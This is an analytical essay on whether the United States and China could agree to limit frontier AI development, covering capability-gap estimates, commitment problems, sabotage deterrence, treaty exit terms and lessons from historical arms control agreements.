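Two governments can fear the same loss of control and trust the same inspectors, yet still disagree about where to stop. Freezing development today would keep the leading country ahead, so the follower wants compensation or more time before it accepts a freeze. The leader resists a common ceiling because it would get there first and then have to wait while the follower caught up. Even if both prefer either deal to a race, each may hold out for the one that favors it.

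Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would give up the American lead, because it caps new training below the level leading developers have already reached. American negotiators could object to that cap. American companies would keep the models they have, so part of their advantage would survive for a while, and Chinese negotiators could object to that.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary with the method. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, while Inc. Russia (2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects newer estimates from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a firm that rates models.

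| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, across many abilities | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles: 81.1 and 83.4 | 3% |
| Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Best scores on an index of many tests: 47 and 65 | 28% |

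The figures in months estimate how long ago an American model could do what the Chinese model can do now. The percentages depend on which tests the analysts chose, and a test on which both models score highly will show a small gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May, but only three of LiveBench's top 15 models in September were Chinese. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so its 28% is hard to compare with older results. The estimates in months are closer to each other and to the seven-month average that Finke uses. They may understate the American lead, because outsiders can usually test only the models that developers have released.

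Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap may also widen to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Several Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

A large lead gives a country more room to slow down alone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American and Chinese developers now progress at the same speed and the Americans then halve theirs, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months, and a three-month lead would last six.

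But a large lead makes a joint agreement harder. The further behind the follower is, the more it loses from a freeze and the more the leader loses from a common ceiling. If the two countries were level, a freeze and a common ceiling would be the same deal. Policies that widen the lead may therefore make Washington more willing to slow down on its own while making an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

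It is also unclear whether any lead would satisfy Washington. People there told Qian that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead, but nobody could say how far ahead was enough. Qian thinks that fear of losing the race, more than test results, determines how safe the lead feels. If so, the lead Washington considers sufficient could keep changing, whatever the tests showed.

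### Why a fair deal may not last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A deal may suit both sides today, but a side that grows stronger can demand better terms later, and it cannot convincingly promise not to.

Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in every round, and each values the next round at 90% of the current one, so the whole stream is worth 10. War would reduce each side's payoff by 2, and the winner would take the whole stream. Today each side has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 3 from war (half of 10, minus 2). Splitting evenly forever would give each side 5, so both would prefer that to war.

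Now suppose that A's chance of winning will rise to 80% in the next round and stay there. B would then expect to gain nothing from a war (20% of 10, minus 2), so A could demand everything and B would give in. Before then, A can offer B at most all of the present round, which is worth 1. B can get 3 by fighting now, so it fights. With these numbers, B attacks whenever it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 58%.

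B knows exactly what A wants in this example, and A need not be hostile. Fearon stresses that the weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Rendall and colleagues trace the idea that power shifts cause war to Thucydides, and they expect an AI race to create fears of such a shift. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as an especially important source of danger.

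Either country could grow stronger than the other. Under a common ceiling, China would catch up and might then ask for more influence over the rules. Without an agreement, or under one that allowed research to continue, the United States might turn its lead into a military advantage that nobody could match. Each government could want to avoid losing control of AI and still refuse a deal that would leave it weaker in five years.

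Fearon also challenges the idea that a trust dilemma alone could keep two states from cooperating, because he thinks they could easily solve it by talking. But he is describing states that both know they are in a trust dilemma, and Washington and Beijing may not be sure they are in one.

A leader in AI could promise never to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. It identifies two difficulties: a penalty that looks severe now may seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and the people in charge may change or may want different things once they have that power. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought breaking it benefited the United States, and other countries might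 no longer be able to impose a punishment.

The promise would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

A promise is more likely to work if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it to end China's independence. The combined risk is 10%. An American promise that cut the 40% to 20% would reduce the combined risk to 5%, which might be low enough for Beijing not to gamble on a war. Patell and Guest accept that a promise would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of both American superiority and hostility.

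### Smaller steps and shared benefits

Staged limits can help by spreading a shift in power over time. In the example above, B fights if A's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 80% in one round. If A's chance instead rises to 57%, 65%, 74% and then 80%, B never does better by fighting, as long as A gives B at least 96% of what is at stake in each of the first three rounds and 60% in the fourth. Preventing a fight in this example therefore takes both gradual change and generous compensation.

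Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full treaty in stages, and Finke proposes raising a compute cap in small steps. But even a small increase in the number of operations allowed may shift the balance of power considerably. If one permitted training run produced a system that could automate AI research, the balance might shift faster than the parties could compensate each other.

The compensation could be shared benefits. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban gives similar help with chemistry. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

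Some benefits also give the recipient more power, which brings back the commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and a war followed. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes have the same basic mechanism as preventive wars. A shipment of advanced chips is more like those islands than like a payment, because China could use the chips to catch up and then bargain harder. Methods for keeping AI under control would be safer to offer, since they reduce the danger to both sides, although some could also make a rival's systems more useful.

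The leader could instead offer supervised access to its own computers. This would shift less power, but the follower would have to trust the leader not to withdraw the access. Iran took a similar risk in 2015, when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran at first kept to the limits, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified.

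### Withholding chips

States could use chip sanctions to punish a breach of an agreement without force. Such sanctions are already affecting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware noted reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, postponed some releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asia.

However, a threat to withhold chips deters a breach only if the other side is still receiving them. The United States already restricts sales, so it has less left to withhold. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance and restore them after a breach, but this would give the other side a source of power in the meantime.

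The threat may also weaken over time. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence said in October that China's progress raised doubts about how much the export restrictions achieve. If Beijing expects to need fewer foreign chips in two years, it has a reason to delay an agreement that Washington would prefer to sign now.

### Threatening a rival's project

A state that trusts neither promises nor sanctions might threaten to sabotage its rival's AI project. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on such threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks range from secretly corrupting a training run to physically damaging a data centre. The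 proposal also includes steps to make the threats less dangerous, such as explaining in advance how a response would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. States would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it would be better to make the threats predictable. The proposal also offers an answer to Fearon's problem. He notes that a weakening state would not need to attack early if it could commit itself to fighting later. In the same way, a follower that was sure it could stop a superintelligence project at the last stage could wait. The proposal could work even if neither government feared losing control of its own AI, as long as each feared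 its rival's response.

Deterrence depends on red lines, limits that a state threatens to punish others for crossing. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a red line must be clear, and rivals must be able to monitor it. The paper's example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. Developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it during or after training, so a rival watching from outside would have to strike on a guess or risk striking too late.

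*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, which also published the draft treaty, criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. The proposal requires each state to be able to follow the other's progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal admits. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a victim may not know who attacked it, or be able to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence had fewer of these problems.

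Poor information could also lead to attacks on permitted projects. Suppose one in ten of a rival's large projects is prohibited, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 80% of those but wrongly suspect 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 80 prohibited ones and 45 permitted ones. If a state attacked every flagged project, 36% of its targets would be permitted projects.

Each attack could start a wider conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the destruction of data centres as a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Leaders might therefore never carry out the threat, and it would then deter nobody. Or they might carry it out because they believed their country's survival was at stake, and Patell and Guest warn that such a government could accept a risk of nuclear war. Secretly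 sabotaging a training run is less provocative than a missile strike, but the victim can repair the damage and start again, and the attacker may not be able to keep repeating the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a frightened superpower would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory of it, but that doesn't make the red lines easier to see. A treaty that limited compute would set a clearer line than a rival's guess about capability, and inspectors could check whether anyone had crossed it. Scher and colleagues propose disrupting a forbidden project only as a last resort, after pressure such as economic sanctions and visa bans. The threat of sabotage seems more useful for enforcing such a treaty than for replacing it.

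### How an agreement ends

A government deciding whether to sign will also ask how it could get out. In July 2026 Finke compared the exit terms of treaties on nuclear weapons (START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty), biological weapons, warships (the Washington Naval Treaty), the climate (the Paris Agreement) and the ozone layer (the Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol). He found that none of them sets specific criteria that, once met, would end the whole treaty. Most instead set out how an individual state may leave. START did have a time limit, and a single party's notice could end the Washington treaty for everyone, but none of the treaties sets out how its members would know that the danger had passed.

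AI needs such a condition more than most of these subjects do, because the signatories would be giving up something they expect to want later. Finke judges the possible conditions by four tests, ranked in this order: how accurately they track the real danger, how well they preserve each state's sovereignty, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether they have worked before. His ratings on the first three follow.

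| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| One state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
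| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

The rating for incidents looks generous. Finke himself points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident, and that a period without incidents under the limit would not show that AI would be safe without it.

Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limit, but it is difficult to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty's limit had been relaxed because of the first result, it would have been relaxed too early.

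Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that address AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

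A limit with no end date is harder to agree to because it may outlast the danger. Suppose a country gains 3 units a year from a limit until researchers learn how to control advanced AI, and loses 1 unit a year in growth after that. If they succeed after five years, the country gains 15 units and loses 25 under a 30-year limit, but gains 15 and loses only 5 under a ten-year limit. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause, although all the parties can agree to end it. Before signing such a treaty, Beijing would have to consider that if it froze the American lead, Washington could keep it in force by refusing consent to end it.

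Easy exits cause the opposite problem. If each of two governments has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the agreement has a 35% chance of lasting five years. Reducing each government's annual chance of leaving to 2% raises the agreement's chance of lasting to 82%. A government that expects its rival to leave will prepare to leave too, which makes the collapse more likely.

Four months' notice gives limited protection. Finke matched it to the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that signatories could respond to an outsider that had started building one. But if the cap covered only training, a signatory could build large data centres for running existing models, give notice, and start using them for training the day the notice expired. Its rivals would need spare data centres of their own to keep up. The five-year deadline has a similar weakness, since a state that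 wanted to leave could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could approve the conditions instead, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being left out.

Finke expects governments that believe more strongly in the danger of losing control of AI to care less about sovereignty and precedent. They would probably accept a longer commitment in return for more confidence that the other side would stay in the agreement.

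### States outside the agreement

An agreement can work without states or developers that are far behind and cannot quickly catch up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. An AI agreement could fail in its purpose if even one capable outsider lost control of its system.

Signatories can tolerate an outsider's absence for longer if it is further behind and develops AI more slowly. If the next closest developer needed 24 months at its normal speed to catch up with a paused United States and China, roughly as Scher and colleagues estimate, it would catch up three years before Finke's five-year term ended. The signatories would have to slow it to 40% of its normal speed to keep it from overtaking them during the term. They could slow it slightly less under a compute cap, since their own models would still improve.

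The two leading countries could slow a country outside the agreement by restricting its chip supply or imposing sanctions, or they could offer it benefits for joining. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly every other state would eventually sign. Chip restrictions should work better against a small country than against China, which can develop its own chips. They would work badly if a signatory secretly supplied the outsider, perhaps to keep a project going where inspectors couldn't reach it.

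The deal starts to break down when a signatory believes an outsider could overtake it. Finke includes the right to withdraw mainly for this situation, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He also thinks such a chance might legally count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which could release a state even from a treaty with no exit clause. If the most capable outsiders joined before the limits took effect, the United States and China could therefore accept stricter exit terms with each other.

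## What past arms control shows

Governments have argued over unequal positions, inspections and exit terms before, mostly when trying to limit weapons, and they have seldom reached agreement. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is fewer than one a year worldwide, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count is also generous, because it includes settlements that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and deals between countries with fairly good relations. Coe and Vaynman note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. They suspect that spy satellites and electronic communications explain the increase, because these gave states new ways to check on a rival without its permission.

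Six well-known attempts at arms control show why some got further than others. They differed in what the parties feared, how equal the parties were, whether they could check compliance and what they gave up. They also differed in how many of four steps the parties completed: opening talks, agreeing on a text, complying with it and reducing the danger.

### The Washington Naval Treaty (1922)

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battle fleets, but they feared the expense and the chance of a war in the Pacific. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry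 guns larger than 16 inches, and the parties agreed to start building almost none for ten years.

Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories. Britain gave up its long naval supremacy, and the United States gave up the chance to outbuild everyone. A fixed ratio with a concession to the weaker side was one answer to the problem of where to freeze an unequal race.

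Spies could count battleships but could not tell whether one was slightly over the weight limit. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty thought such breaches hardly mattered.

Spending on large warships stayed down for more than a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers instead. Finke notes that several parties broke the treaty, some only in spirit and some outright. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Fear of an arms race may not have been the only reason for the agreement. The war had left governments short of money, and Congress might have refused to pay for the ships that American negotiators offered to give up.

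### The Baruch Plan (1946)

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 caused much greater fear. Many people, including many in the elite, saw nuclear technology as a threat to human existence, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials for bombs, and only it could carry out dangerous nuclear work. No great power could veto its own punishment for a breach. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The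 Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

The parties were very unequal when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, since only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame its failure on early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Checking compliance would have meant letting foreign inspectors into Stalin's Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world.

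Both governments had reason to fear atomic war, but each wanted the other to take the first risk, which is how cooperation fails in a trust dilemma. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project within weeks of Hiroshima, and he may have wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the United States offered. In that case, a fairer plan would have failed too. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, which did little to reassure him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

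### The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Finke writes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more. American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

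Both agreements were easy to check. Either side would notice if the hotline stopped working, and tests above ground release debris that a rival can detect from outside the country. Underground tests were harder to check because they can be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

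Neither side gave up much. The United States had far more long-range weapons, and it kept them. Both countries continued testing underground, and each eventually carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Radioactive fallout decreased, and leaders could reach each other faster in a crisis, but the arms race continued.

The hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty both came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests the crisis helped bring them about. However, talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and public anger about fallout had been growing for years. Washington and Moscow also hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop bombs. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China tested its first bomb 14 months later.

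### SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972)

In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators discussed a freeze on long-range nuclear weapons and failed to agree. Eight years later they accepted a similar one. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the agreement possible, because by then each side could count the other's missile silos from space and no longer needed inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and could have up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors per area, and a later protocol cut this to one area. Each side promised not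 to interfere with the other's satellites.

The ABM Treaty addressed the fear that a country with a good missile defence might strike first and expect to survive the reply. A rival would build more missiles to get through such a defence. But fear of instability was only one motive for the treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes of arms control negotiations, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. According to Coe and Vaynman, Maurer emphasises that the United States favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Officials who wanted a safer world could therefore support the same treaty as officials who wanted to hold the Soviet Union back.

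Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and Soviet officials admitted the breach six years later. A more serious problem was that SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals grew. Better algorithms could undermine a cap on training compute in the same way.

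The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush's stated reason, quoted by Finke, was that the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states.

### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Governments feared that many countries could afford to make such weapons and that nobody could predict their effects. The members were very unequal in power, but this mattered less than usual because few thought they needed the weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

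The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections. Instead, according to Wasil and colleagues, members share information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected breaches. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories until it employed tens of thousands of people. Defectors began exposing the programme in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

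The lack of inspections made cheating easy, but it may not fully explain the Soviet programme. Some Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too, so distrust may have contributed. Inspectors might also have missed the programme, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' secrets, according to Wasil and colleagues.

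The closest any of the six cases came to a loss of control was in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities hid the accident, blaming the deaths on contaminated meat, and continued the biological weapons programme.

### The INF Treaty (1987)

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States started placing its own missiles there in 1983. Some could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders little time to tell an attack from a false alarm.

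Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF, ran from 1980 to 1983 and collapsed. The United States had demanded inspections at any time and place, but later concluded it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it asked for close monitoring of a single missile factory. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders also changed their minds, after deciding that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

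The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

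Fear of nuclear war alone does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, because that fear was probably at least as great in 1983, when the talks broke down. Vaynman's emphasis on domestic politics fits this case. Moscow had new leaders, and the Iran-Contra scandal and losses in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan, so each side became less certain that the other would cheat. Politics and inspection methods changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

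The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty removed ground-launched intermediate-range missiles from Europe for more than two decades. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that the treaty banned.

| Case | Main fear | Balance between the parties | How they could check | What they gave up | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Cost of a naval race, war in the Pacific | Fixed ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies | Spies | Planned battleships and some Pacific fortifications | Compliance with some breaches; less danger for a time |
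| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war | American monopoly | Would have needed inspectors in a closed state | Nothing | Talks only |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | War by accident, fallout | American lead, but both vulnerable | Sensors outside the rival's territory | Tests above ground | Compliance; slightly less danger |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | A first strike behind missile defences | Roughly equal | Satellites | New launchers and nationwide defences | Compliance with one major breach; race moved to warheads |
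| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Cheap weapons with unpredictable effects | Many unequal members | No inspections | Weapons that many members did not want | A text, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Attack with little warning | Soviet lead in missile numbers | Satellites and limited inspections | 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | Compliance and less danger for over two decades |

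### What the cases support

Of these cases, fear was greatest in 1946, but the parties reached no agreement. A deal required intrusive inspections, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and neither side would go first. In 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for measures that required few concessions and no inspectors. If AI follows this pattern, a serious incident would be more likely to lead to a hotline or a narrow ban than to a limit on the strongest models.

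A dangerous incident might not lead to any agreement. The Sverdlovsk leak did not, and neither did a false alarm in September 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles. The Soviet Union kept both events secret, so neither could give the two governments a shared experience of danger. In the Cuban crisis, both leaders had faced the danger at the same time, and each knew that the other had too.

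Verification also seems to matter, and the best evidence comes from comparing successes with earlier failures. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a freeze in 1964 or on European missiles in 1983, but they reached agreements on both once they found a way to check compliance that both accepted. These comparisons hold the countries and the type of weapon constant, but they cannot rule out that other changes explain the agreements, such as a new leader in Moscow or, by 1972, a Soviet arsenal that had caught up with the American one.

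Rival states have accepted unequal terms in arms control agreements. Japan agreed in 1922 to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile authoritarian states typically violate arms limits once those limits become inconvenient. The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar both fit this view, but the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles under inspection. This record is a stronger reason not to rely on an opponent's word than to avoid making agreements.

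### The failures that are easy to miss

Five of these six attempts produced a signed text, a far higher share than usual. Talks that never began leave almost none of the treaties, memoirs and archives that successful negotiations do. Hatz reports a similar concern among researchers who use nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about possible bias in the records and about learning from a single case, and Toby Ord points out that history can't show what would have happened otherwise.

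Looking only at successes can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that rivals fear a shared disaster on 100 occasions and reach agreement on 10. Compliance is easy to check in 9 of the 10 successes, but also in 60 of the 90 failures. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that easy checking almost always leads to agreement. In fact, only 9 of the 69 easy cases (13%) ended in agreement, which is still about four times the rate for the hard cases, 1 in 31 (3%).

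Researchers can reduce this problem by including races that nobody tried to stop. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition with a nineteenth-century naval race in which Britain and France never attempted arms diplomacy.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows how an arms control agreement can lapse. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). It also allowed 18 inspections a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no treaty limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972 (Federation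 of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* reported. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the limits but stopped sharing the required information, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty's main numerical limits therefore remained in place for three years after verification had broken down.

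Vladimir Putin offered in 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The association wrote that month that no negotiations were under way, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

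China's growing arsenal made a new agreement harder to reach. TRT World put the arsenal at around 600 warheads, growing by about 100 a year. The Trump administration held that future arms control was impossible without China, according to Straight Arrow News. But Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

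Russia's main complaint in 2023 was about the war in Ukraine, not about nuclear weapons. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* attributes the end of arms control's "golden age" to the long decline in US-Russian relations and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan. But hostility elsewhere doesn't have to end cooperation. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

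The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 14 years, New START 15, the ABM Treaty 30 and the INF Treaty 31. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allows underground testing, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, are still in force. The more demanding of these agreements have all ended, although the nuclear danger remains.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most encouraging reading of the nuclear record. It examines how states verified agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted.

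Weaker inspection systems did worse. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. After Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, governments gave inspectors much stronger powers.

Detecting every known attempt is only modest evidence when there were so few. A system that caught half of all violations would have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. Nobody can count the violations that went undiscovered.

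Baker argues that states could check large AI training runs about as well as they have checked nuclear arms, if they prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect specialised chips without exposing the owner's data or software. They would also need to set up a limited system early and expand it when they had the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

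Baker's conclusion applies to training on thousands of chips, so it is less reassuring about small hidden clusters or existing models. He also expected states to put up with less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority in 2023. The incidents of 2026 may have changed that.

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different. Policymakers can learn from it to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead, as the Baruch Plan appeared to do. It also shows that governments will briefly consider radical ideas after a shock, as they did with international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. But several differences between AI and nuclear weapons affect whether an AI agreement could work.

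Governments ordered and owned nearly every weapon in the six cases, so they could stop a battleship by cancelling a contract. Cancelling a government contract might not stop a frontier AI developer, which has its own investors and customers.

Scrapping a battleship or an SS-20 also cost the civilian economy almost nothing, whereas a limit on AI training would hold back products that people want to buy. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because states can run reactors under inspection without building bombs. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, Hatz notes, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who steals a model can copy it as often as they like, which a thief can't do with a warhead.

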